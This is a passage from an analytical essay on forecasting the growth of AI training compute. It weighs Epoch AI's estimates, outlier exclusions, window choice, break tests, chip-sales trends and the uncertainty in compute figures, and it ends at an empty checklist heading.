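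Including the two programs hardly changes the growth rate over the full period from 2010, moving it from 5.30× to 5.26×/year. They affect the recent trend more because the slope formula multiplies each model's compute by the distance of its date from the average date. In a window from 2010 to 2024, a model from 2017 is near the middle, so it raises the whole line without changing its slope much. In the recent trend, the same model is at the start, where a high point flattens the line. The size of the effect also depends on the type of line. If the fit allows compute to jump to a new level in 2018, recent growth is 4.4×/year with the two programs and 4.8×/year without them.

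Removing outliers can also change which other models count. When Sevilla and colleagues removed the two AlphaGo programs from their series of record-setting models for 2016–2022, the series grew from seven models to nine, because models that had fallen short of AlphaGo's record now counted as records.

Epoch AI says it excluded the two AlphaGo programs because they were game-playing systems that spent most of their compute simulating games to produce training data. Some evidence supports treating games separately. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend among 13 game-playing systems, with a 95% interval from no growth to about 13×/year. But the same reason applies equally to other game-playing programs, such as DeepMind's AlphaStar, and Epoch AI names only the AlphaGo programs as exclusions. It seems to have removed them because they were far from the trend line, and then described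 what was unusual about them.

The case for excluding systems like AlphaGo because they spent their compute generating their own training data has also weakened over time. Reasoning models learn partly from their own attempts at problems, and DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during that stage. If reasoning training becomes a large part of the biggest runs, analysts can no longer exclude a system on those grounds. Leaving out AlphaGo was reasonable in 2024 for a forecast about language models, but it was harder to justify for a forecast of the largest run of any kind, since DeepMind did use that much compute.

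### Single companies and the GPT series

The three company rows use each developer's own running top 10. The difference between Meta's 7.1×/year and Google DeepMind's 4.9×/year could easily be chance, because it is little more than one standard error. Epoch AI left out Anthropic because it had released too few models to show a trend.

Narrowing the sample further makes the estimate too uncertain to be of much use. Epoch AI found growth of 10.9× per year for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, with a 90% interval of 4.0× to 62.6×. Extending both ends of that interval from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025 gives a high forecast over 700 times the low one.

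The average of 10.9× also hides a steep slowdown. Lohn counts about 250 days between the first GPT and the second, another 500 to the third and another 1,000 to the fourth. Each generation used around 100 times as much compute as the last. These rough figures imply growth of about 800×/year, then 29×, then 5.4×. By the last step, OpenAI was growing its flagship models at about the same rate as everyone else.

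GPT-5 broke this pattern. Another 100-fold increase from GPT-4 would have required about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a run half that size would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs that OpenAI had at the start of 2025. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model. Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. A series that follows a brand name therefore depends partly on what the company calls its models.

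### The case for 4–5× a year

Epoch AI recommended 4–5×/year as a summary of its results. Compute grew 4.1×/year for notable models over the whole period, 4.2× for recent frontier models and 5.0× for recent top language models. It grew close to 5×/year at two of the three companies. Epoch AI attributed the much higher rate for language models to catching up. A trend of 4–5×/year starting from GPT-3 also came close to the actual size of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

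The rows share many of the same models, so this agreement is less impressive than it would be between separate sets. GPT-4 belongs in six of the eight rows: notable models, frontier models, recent frontier models, notable language models, recent top language models and OpenAI models. Gemini 1.0 Ultra also belongs in six, with Google DeepMind's row in place of OpenAI's. Epoch AI had to estimate the compute of both models. If its estimates were too high, most of the growth rates would be too high as well, and they would still agree with each other.

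The company rows come closest to independent evidence, because no model belongs to more than one of them, but they are imprecise. OpenAI's interval of 2.5× to 10.2× is consistent with growth of 4–5×/year, but also with 3× or 8×.

Later results are similar. Epoch AI's bootstrap fit gave growth of about 4.2×/year since 2018, and this changed little between the top 5, 10 and 15 models or between starting years from 2017 to 2019. Epoch AI's current estimate for top language models is 5×/year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. These fits come from updated versions of the same database, so only the newly added models are new evidence.

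Epoch AI's summary sets aside low results (3.3× with AlphaGo, 3.7× under the older rule) as well as high ones, which counts in its favour. The overlapping rows also show that the estimate depends little on whether one counts typical models or the largest recent ones. But 4–5× is a range of central estimates, and readers could easily mistake it for a confidence interval. The confidence interval for recent top language models alone is 3.1× to 7.3×.

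### Rules for leaving something out

The cases above suggest some working rules:

1. Write down the selection rule before fitting the line. An analyst who has already seen the slope will find it easy to think of reasons against an inconvenient model.
2. Leave out a series because its models differ from the ones in the forecast, or because they started far below the frontier. A surprising growth rate is a reason to investigate a series, but it isn't enough to reject one.
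3. Leave out an outlier only for a reason that would apply to every similar model, including those close to the line. If AlphaGo Zero goes because it played games, AlphaStar should go too.
4. Be wary of fits to fewer than about ten models. Epoch AI used that minimum for each segment when it fitted bent lines. A tiny series can stay in as an illustration, but its central estimate shouldn't influence the forecast.
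5. Try at least one different type of rule as well as different cut-offs, and publish the growth rate with and without anything left out.

Under these rules, a forecaster in May 2024 who wanted to predict the largest training run would have relied mainly on two of the eight rows: recent frontier models, at 4.2×/year, and recent top language models, at 5.0×/year. Those rows still support Epoch AI's range, but the two samples probably share most of their recent models.

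The declaration can be short. For the first of those rows, it might read: "We counted models from all fields that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they were released, from 2018 to May 2024. Growth is 4.2×/year without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and 3.3×/year with them. We left these two out because most of their compute was used to simulate games. We kept other game-playing systems." The last sentence is slightly embarrassing but worth including, because readers can then see that the exclusion was selective and decide whether to use 3.3× instead.

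## Choosing how much history to use

After choosing the models, a forecaster has to decide when the trend line should start. A longer estimation window makes the slope more precise, but it may include conditions that no longer hold.

### How error grows as the window shrinks

The slope's standard error was s / √Σ(t − t̄)², with s for the scatter around the line. Suppose that m models come out each year at even intervals and the window is W years long. It then holds mW models, and the average squared distance of a release date from the middle of the window is W²/12. This gives

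Σ(t − t̄)² ≈ mW · W²/12 = mW³/12

standard error ≈ s · √(12/m) / W^(3/2)

Halving the window therefore multiplies the error by 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. Having half as many models accounts for a factor of about 1.4. The shorter span accounts for the remaining factor of two, because the same vertical scatter tilts a short line more than a long one.

The table assumes that true growth is 4×/year, ten models come out each year, and s is 0.5 OOM.

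| Window | Standard error (OOM/year) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 0.024 | 3.7–4.4× |
| 4 years | 0.068 | 3.1–5.2× |
| 2 years | 0.19 | 1.9–8.3× |
| 1 year | 0.55 | 0.5–32× |

Using a shorter window also widens the interval in real data. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 98 models from 2010 to 2022, and the 95% interval for its slope converts to 3.8–5.3×/year. For 2016 to 2022 alone, the interval was 2.3–5.5×/year, which is 2.7 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. The shorter window still held 79 models, so most of the lost precision came from the shorter time span.

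Epoch AI's intervals for notable models are 3.7–4.6×/year over fourteen years and 1.5–11.8×/year over the last 27 months. These imply standard errors of 0.029 and 0.27 OOM/year, so the error for the shorter window is about 9.5 times as large. The formula gives a ratio of 16 for windows of those lengths. The difference would be explained if the database holds about three times as many models per year for the recent period as for the whole.

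These errors also show when a short window is worth its noise. The expected squared error of the long-window estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, the gap between the long-run rate and the current one. The long window wins as long as

bias < √(0.27² − 0.029²) ≈ 0.27 OOM/year

which is a factor of 1.9 in the yearly growth rate. So unless growth had really fallen below about 2.2×/year or risen above 7.7×/year, a forecaster in May 2024 would have done better with the fourteen-year line.

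A long line is slow to register change, however. With evenly spaced data, its slope is a weighted average of the growth rates at every moment in the window. The weight is 6u(1 − u), where u runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so growth in the middle counts most and growth at either end counts for almost nothing. The most recent fraction f of the window supplies a share of the slope equal to

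3f² − 2f³

When a straight trend line is fitted to data spread evenly over time, growth in the last quarter of the window gets 16% of the weight in the fitted slope. In a twelve-year window, growth in the final year gets only 2%. If a forecaster adds this year's models to a long series and the slope holds steady, they have learned very little about whether growth changed this year.

### The dispute of 2018 to 2022

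Between 2018 and 2022, three analyses of training compute found very different growth rates. OpenAI's *AI and compute* used 15 systems from 2012 to 2018 and found a doubling time of 3.4 months. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled soon after OpenAI published its figure. Sevilla and colleagues report that Lyzhov's doubling time for 2018 to 2020 was more than two years. They then assembled a dataset of 123 systems and found two trends, one for regular models and a slower one for large models.

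The last column of the table extends each rate from GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023). The actual increase was about 68-fold.

| Analysis | Systems | Dates | Doubling time | Implied growth, GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 940-fold |
| Lyzhov | 7 added to the 15 | 2018–2020 | over 24 months | under 3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular models | 72 | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 60-fold |
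| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 16 | September 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 10-fold |

Sevilla and colleagues attribute the conflict to a jump in late 2015, when a few large companies began to train models with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the existing trend. A line fitted from 2012 to 2018 starts on the lower trend and ends on the upper one, so its slope includes the jump. A line that starts after the jump excludes it, and Lyzhov's started near AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptionally large amount of compute even for the upper trend.

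The arithmetic supports this explanation. Doubling every 5.7 months would have given only about 1,650-fold growth over the five years in which OpenAI measured a 300,000-fold increase. Multiplying that by a 100- to 1,000-fold jump gives 165,000 to 1.65 million, which includes OpenAI's figure.

The two-trend interpretation is less certain than this suggests. Sevilla and colleagues, who picked out the large models by eye, say that other readings of the data are possible. They also found that the compute used by record-setting models grew equally fast before and after September 2015, which weakens the case that a new era began then. But their main result doesn't depend on the split. A single line through all 98 models gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, and starting in 2012 instead of 2010 changes this only to 5.7. Most of the disagreement disappears with a larger sample and a longer window.

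GPT-4 was clearly a large model, yet the growth rate for regular models predicted its training compute almost exactly, while the rate for large models gave a figure six times too low. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown among large models might be noise, since they had only 16 of them. One model isn't enough to show which trend was right, but a forecaster who chose the shorter, more relevant series over the longer, general one would have made a less accurate prediction for GPT-4.

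The 3.4-month figure was still in use in early 2022, when Lohn and Musser extrapolated training costs from it and concluded that the growth was unsustainable and might already be slowing. They were right that it could not last, but by then models had been growing more slowly for about four years.

### Testing for a break

A forecaster can also ask the data whether the trend broke. The usual method is to fit a straight line, then a line with a bend or a jump, and see whether the more complicated one fits enough better to justify itself. It always fits at least as well, because it has more parameters to adjust. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for them. For a least-squares fit to n models, with k parameters and a total squared error of SSE,

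BIC = n · ln(SSE/n) + k · ln(n)

A lower score is better. With 100 models, each extra parameter adds ln(100) ≈ 4.6 points to the score. By convention, a difference of more than 10 points counts as very strong evidence for the option with the lower score.

Epoch AI made this comparison in 2024 with four curve shapes. The hyperbolic curve, in the last column, represents growth that keeps accelerating. Scores can be compared only within a row.

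| Series | Straight line | Bend | Jump | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 1,351.9 | 1,358.1 | 1,361.3 | 1,354.5 |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 261.6 |
| Frontier models, with AlphaGo | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 276.1 |
| Top 10 language models | 151.2 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 169.9 |
| Google DeepMind's top models | 186.2 | 160.1 | 152.5 | 193.9 |

The trend has a clear break for frontier models but not for notable models. With the two AlphaGo programs excluded, a trend with a break fits the frontier data better than a straight line by 21 points, and it also fits better in all 1,000 resampled datasets. The best estimate for the date of the break is January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Lohn found in 2023 that frontier growth slowed after about 2017, but this adds only a little support because Lohn also used Epoch AI's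 data.

The evidence that the trend changed is much stronger than the evidence about how it changed. A bend scores slightly better than a jump when the two AlphaGo programs are excluded and clearly worse when they are included, so the choice between them depends on those two models. This is why the estimates given earlier for growth since 2018 range from 3.3× to 4.8× a year.

Epoch AI also tested the shapes by cross-validation. It held out a tenth of the models at a time, fitted each shape to the rest and measured the error on the held-out models. For frontier models without AlphaGo, the bend cut the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51. For Google DeepMind's models, the jump scored 34 points better on BIC but raised the cross-validation error from 1.37 to 1.50, and Epoch AI kept the straight line.

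Searching for a break can also produce false alarms, because when every possible date is tried, one may fit well by chance. For notable models, a chi-squared test favoured the bend (p = 0.011) but BIC rejected it. With the bend, the interval for recent growth ran from 3.9× to about 107,000× a year, because in some resampled datasets the best break fell in late 2023, with only a few months of data after it.

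Knowing why a trend changed is therefore a better reason to drop older data than a small improvement in BIC. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed around 2018 because early developers had far more computing power available than they were using, which let them scale up quickly until training runs reached about 10²² FLOP. Beyond that, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. If this is right, the fast growth before 2018 can't return, and a forecaster can safely exclude the data from that period. Epoch AI isn't confident in the explanation, which is a reason to still give the older data some weight.

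Waiting also helps. Newer data have narrowed Epoch AI's interval for recent top language models from 3.1–7.3×/year to 4–6×/year.

### Giving old data less weight

A hard cut-off treats a model released the day after it as fully informative and one released the day before as worthless. Exponential discounting replaces the cliff with a slope. Each model gets a weight

w = 2^(−a/h)

where a is its age in years and h is the half-life, the age at which a model counts half as much as a new one. The weights then go into the slope formula, with weighted averages for t̄ and ȳ:

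b = Σw(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σw(t − t̄)²

Applied to the ten record-setting models from GPT-3 to Grok 4, with ages counted back from Grok 4's release in July 2025, this gives:

| Half-life | Weight on GPT-3 | Growth per year | Standard error (OOM/year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1 | 4.8× | 0.051 |
| 2 years | 0.17 | 5.0× | 0.058 |
| 1 year | 0.03 | 5.1× | 0.073 |

The growth rate hardly changes, which suggests that record-setters grew steadily over these five years. The one-year half-life increases the standard error by over 40%.

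Another option is to fit the line from several starting dates and average the slopes. For the same models, fits starting from GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 give growth of 4.8×, 5.3× and 4.6× a year, with a geometric mean of 4.9×. Averaging makes the estimate depend less on any one starting date, which is useful when nobody knows whether or when the trend broke. If the date of a break is well established, including earlier starting dates only adds obsolete data.

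Even then, data from before the break can be worth something while the new trend is young. Let v₁ and v₂ be the squared standard errors of the old and new slopes, and δ the true difference between them. If the errors are independent, the mixture with the smallest expected squared error gives the old slope a weight of

λ = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂ + δ²)

The frontier slowdown shows how the best weight on the old slope falls as data accumulate after a break. Growth after 2018 was 4.2×/year. A single line fitted to the data since 2010 gives 5.3×/year, which implies growth of about 6.3×/year before the break, so δ is 0.18 OOM/year. The old slope's standard error is about 0.04. In early 2020, two years after the break, the new slope's standard error would have been about 0.23 and the best weight on the old slope about 61%, so a forecaster who had correctly spotted the slowdown should still have relied mostly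 on the old rate. Four years after the break, the new slope's error would have been about 0.08 and the weight about 17%. By May 2024, the error was about 0.04 and the weight was 5%.

In practice δ is unknown, and an analyst who has just discovered a break will usually overestimate it, because a break is easier to detect when it looks larger than it is. This is a reason to keep a little more of the old data than the formula gives.

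### The chip-sales revision of 2026

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity from AI chips had grown 3.3×/year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. In late October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You put growth since 2024 at 2.5×/year. Epoch AI fitted the earlier estimate to quarterly sales, although its headline refers to total capacity and the table above therefore lists it under the stock of chips. The two rates therefore describe the same quantity over different periods.

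The difference comes mostly from 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly 6× as developers and cloud companies bought Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nvidia's sales had been almost flat in the second half of 2022, growing at about 1.2×/year. If the window runs to the end of 2025, the weights derived above give 16% to 2022, 34% to 2023 and 50% to 2024 and 2025 combined. With those weights, the geometric mean of 1.2×, 6× and 2.5× is 3.0×/year, well inside the interval around 3.3×. The earlier figure therefore averaged periods with very different growth rates, and sales may never have grown at 3.3×/year for long.

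Starting in 2024 is reasonable because the surge had an identifiable cause and Epoch AI's coverage of chip makers widens that year. Neither reason depends on the slope. The choice matters because three more years of growth at 3.3× a year would multiply quarterly sales by 36, while growth at 2.5× a year would multiply them by 16.

A longer window also makes 2.5× look fairly normal. An older Epoch AI estimate puts growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips at 2.3× per year since 2019. At the time of the estimate, Hopper chips such as the H100 made up 77% of that total. The series is only a rough check because it covers one company and measures accumulated computing power rather than yearly additions, but it suggests that 2023 was the exception.

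### A further slowdown, or a lull?

Epoch AI reports signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and there is too little data to detect anything but a large slowdown. If quarterly sales deviate from their trend by only 0.1 OOM, or about 26%, then splitting the ten quarters from early 2024 to mid-2026 into two halves gives each half's slope a standard error of 0.13 OOM/year, and the difference between the slopes a standard error of 0.18. Growth would have to fall from 2.5× to about 1.3× a year before a 90% interval for that difference excluded zero. A smaller slowdown could easily be real without being statistically significant.

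Past transitions between chip generations give better evidence. The figures below are totals across the chip types in Epoch AI's sales tables, with each of the first Blackwell chips counted as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Quarter | Nvidia sales (thousand H100-equivalents) | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 74 | +4% |
| Q4 2022 | 77 | +4% |
| Q1 2023 | 92 | +19% |
| Q2 2023 | 212 | +131% |
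| Q3 2023 | 343 | +62% |
| Q4 2023 | 450 | +31% |
| Q1 2024 | 571 | +27% |
| Q2 2024 | 682 | +19% |
| Q3 2024 | 832 | +22% |
| Q4 2024 | 1,240 | +49% |

Sales stalled before the H100 arrived in volume and then more than doubled in one quarter. Growth slowed again in mid-2024, to a little over 2×/year, until Blackwell brought another jump. A trend fitted to the middle quarters of 2024 would have shown a slowdown just before it ended. In Epoch AI's data, the amount of computing a dollar buys followed a similar pattern, staying nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell.

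The conditions for another lull were present in 2026. Nvidia had begun to ship its Rubin chips but had recognised no revenue from them by the quarter that ended in July. But two earlier transitions are a small sample, and the first coincided with the boom in demand after ChatGPT, so the new chips don't explain all of the growth in sales. The sales figures in the table are also smoother than actual sales, because Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters and Epoch AI interpolates between them.

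Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in H100-equivalents, which is evidence against a general slowdown. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that the number of chips rose by only about 65% and that a shift to more powerful chips accounts for the rest of the increase. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, name the doubling as one contributor to the 2.5× trend. Extrapolating the doubling would be a mistake, since doubling every quarter means growing 16× per year.

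The lull seems the more likely explanation, but the case for it depends heavily on two product launches. A forecaster in December 2026 could reasonably keep 2.5×/year as the central estimate and allow for growth closer to 2×/year in the lower part of the range. Two or three quarters of Rubin sales should show which explanation is right. If sales growth stays low after Rubin makes up a large share of Nvidia's revenue, the lull will no longer explain it.

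## Judging the data behind each estimate

For most recent models from the leading labs, the training compute figure is an outsider's estimate, but analysts fit trend lines as if every figure were known. Before giving a growth rate much weight, a forecaster should find out how the analysts got their compute figures and which models are missing from the data.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

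Epoch AI's guide to filling its database, *Estimation*, puts counting a model's operations ahead of multiplying chips by time, because the second method usually requires a guess at utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Large runs typically achieve 30–50%.

OpenAI, for example, reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by V100s, an older Nvidia chip, but not which number format it used. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format, which gives a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and 30% utilisation:

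2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Raising the assumed utilisation from 30% to 50% would increase the compute estimate by two-thirds. Missing details about the number format can matter more. They could change the estimate for MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on one V100 GPU, by a factor of four.

Formulas based on parameter counts can overestimate compute when some of the parameters do little or no arithmetic. The original Transformer had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the 6PD formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A layer-by-layer count gives only 7.0 × 10¹⁸, mainly because 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables that do almost no arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, the analyst should count only the active parameters.

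When developers disclose almost nothing, analysts can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute on the curve that matches the model's score. Its final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven published test estimates were too high. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

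Benchmark estimates should also increasingly overstate compute over time. As algorithms improve, a new model needs less compute to reach a given score, but the curve still gives the amount that older models needed. For that reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores can also give too low a figure, as it probably did for GPT-4.5. The benchmark-based estimate for that model is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the price of using language models, gives 3.8 × 10²⁶, about six times the benchmark figure. The hardware range is more believable because GPT-4.5 was widely seen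 as disappointing, and the benchmark method underestimates the compute of a large model that scores only as well as a good smaller one.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence labels to each model. The third column converts each label's 90% interval to a standard error.

| Label | 90% interval | Standard error (OOM) | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | 0.30 | Reported details, or a guess at utilisation only |
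| Likely | within 10× | 0.61 | Ambiguous details, such as the number format |
| Speculative | within 31× | 0.91 | Plausible ranges for unreported chips and training time |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, since the figure is based on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. Taken literally, the label means GPT-4 used between 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range is implausibly wide, as the low end is under a third of what PaLM used a year earlier. One reason it is too wide is that the label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than its label implies.

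Errors shared between estimates can push a slope in one direction, while independent errors only make it less precise. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's compute by scaling up from a doubtful figure for Grok 3, so any error in the Grok 3 figure carries over to Grok 4's. These are the last two of the ten record-setting models fitted earlier. If both figures are three times too high, the growth rate for those ten models drops from 4.8× to 3.9× a year, and if both are three times too low, it rises to 5.9×. The range from 3.9× to 5.9× is nearly as wide as the 90% interval calculated earlier.

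Even good estimates get revised. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and called the estimate high-precision, but its later list gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Which way the gaps push the trend

Small models seldom meet the criteria for notable models, and Epoch AI's *Inclusion* also favors the version that used the most compute when a family has several sizes. The typical model in the database is therefore larger than the typical model that developers release. Epoch AI warns that its counts of models above a fixed threshold probably fall further short of the true number as the frontier moves away from that threshold. Leaving out small models raises the level of the notable-models trend, and also its slope if the share left out is growing, but it barely affects a trend in the top five.

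Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models to its data within days of release, but less prominent ones can take months. Prominent models tend to be large, so the trend line for notable models probably tilts upwards at its recent end until the others are added. Leaving out the last few months removes most of this bias.

For frontier models, secrecy is the greater worry, and it probably has the opposite effect. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025. Only nine had high-precision estimates, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight others, all from OpenAI or Google, had no figure at all, so a fitted line has to leave them out. If these missing models are among the largest of their time, the line is too low at its recent end and growth looks slower than it was.

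A series of record-setting models is also biased because models with overestimated compute are more likely to appear to set records. Secrecy and overestimation partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate depends on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague", and on an assumption about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, those hours would yield 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so xAI would have needed 56% utilisation to reach the published total. That is a little above the usual range, though xAI may have done some of the work in a faster 8-bit format. Transformer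 reports that some people put Grok 4 at 10²⁷ FLOP and that other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

At 5×/year, the record should have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either nobody had released a model that large or nobody outside the lab could estimate its compute. The record-setters' trend is the same in both cases, because a year without a new record adds no point to the fit. Adding a run of 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026 to the ten record-setters would leave their growth rate at 4.8×/year. Entering Grok 4 a second time, as the record still standing on that date, would lower it to 4.2×/year. A top-five series has a milder form of the same problem, since it leaves out models that fall short of the top five. The 5×/year on Epoch AI's dashboard is therefore weak evidence that growth continued after Grok 4.

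For newer models, outsiders often estimate training compute from the number of chips the lab has. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it used a fifth of them on one run for 100 days at 40% utilisation, the run would use about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or half that with a tenth of the chips. This method estimates what a lab could have done, which may be well above what it did. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

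Another approach is to reason from a company's earlier models. Epoch AI guessed that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because it was bigger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might have matched GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. The database entry was 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A disclosure by Anthropic suggests that this was too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic said its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and in many cases considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so Mythos and Fable may have used more. The largest runs may therefore have kept growing, but the disclosure does show that a model can be at the frontier of capability with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

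### When compute moves into post-training

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Until recently, pretraining used about 100 times as much compute as post-training for most language models, so leaving post-training out of an estimate barely changed the total.

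In September 2025 Epoch AI explained why that had changed. From about September 2024, new reasoning techniques made extra post-training so effective that a developer could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. Epoch AI stresses that these figures are rough and vary by benchmark.

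OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from rivals to release something soon. OpenAI post-trained a smaller model instead, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. This comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

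A trend fitted mostly to pretraining can therefore show a slowdown when total compute hasn't slowed. Grok 3 and Grok 4, the last two models to set compute records, may be an example. Stephanie Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. xAI gave only the ratio, but Epoch AI's totals of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 allow a rough calculation. If both models had the same amount of pretraining, reinforcement learning made up about 5% of Grok 3's compute and a third of Grok 4's. All the growth between them would then have come from reinforcement learning, and a pretraining-only series would show none.

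Including post-training creates a different problem, because it can temporarily raise the measured growth rate. Suppose pretraining compute grows 4×/year for two years while post-training compute rises from almost nothing to half of the total. The total then grows 32-fold instead of 16-fold, or 5.7×/year. The extra growth ends once post-training has caught up with pretraining. Projecting 5.7×/year forward would repeat the mistake of extrapolating from the rapid growth in language model compute between 2017 and 2020.

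Many datasets also mix the two definitions. Epoch AI's totals include pretraining, but its guide puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column when developers describe a stage as fine-tuning or clearly start from a finished model. Reasoning training could be counted either way. A chart in *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, leaves out reinforcement learning for its own model. The stages it counts for the other models vary, and one model's figure covers only the tokens from the middle of its training. A slope fitted to such points partly reflects changes in which training stages are counted.

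It is unclear where a training run begins. Epoch AI asks whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training data for it. Including that compute could make the total many times larger. A forecaster can't settle this question, but should choose one definition and apply it to every model. A definition that counts only pretraining would be wrong for forecasts about the EU's threshold.

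### A second route to the growth rate

An analyst can also estimate the growth of each factor in the hardware formula and check whether their combined growth matches the growth of compute. Epoch AI did this for 63 frontier models released since 2018, leaving out utilisation because the data were poor.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
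| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| The three rates multiplied | 3.65× | |
| Product series, for models with all three figures | 4.27× | 3.58–4.93× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

The three rates multiply to 3.65×/year, below the direct estimate of 4.17×. Over four years, the difference compounds to a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. If an analyst fits trends to all three factors using the same models, the slopes in OOM/year add up exactly to the slope of the product. But some developers reveal their chip count but not their training time, or the reverse, so each rate comes from a different subset of the 63 models. For instance, if the labs with the fastest-growing clusters stopped reporting chip counts, the estimated growth rate for chips would be too low, but the direct estimate could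 still include those labs because their total compute can be estimated in other ways.

The product series supports this explanation. For models with all three figures, growth is 4.27×/year with no adjustment for utilisation, and the difference from the direct estimate is not statistically significant. Rising utilisation is therefore not needed to explain the gap, although it could also account for much of it: utilisation rose by about 1.1×/year among the 22 models with data, and multiplying 3.65 by 1.1 gives 4.0.

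The check is only partly independent. Epoch AI calculated the compute for some models from their chips and training time, so those figures were bound to agree. The check tests the figures only for models whose compute came from counting operations or from the developer. The match shows that the database is internally consistent, but it can't reveal an error in the hardware reports.

The split explains why Epoch AI attributes a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, because 1.53× is a third of 3.65× on a logarithmic scale. Run length has grown more slowly for top language models, at 1.4×/year, which on that scale is only about a fifth of the growth in their compute. Therefore, 3.6×/year suits frontier language models better than 2.9×/year, the other of the two slower growth rates calculated earlier for when runs stop getting longer.

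### A checklist for grading a source

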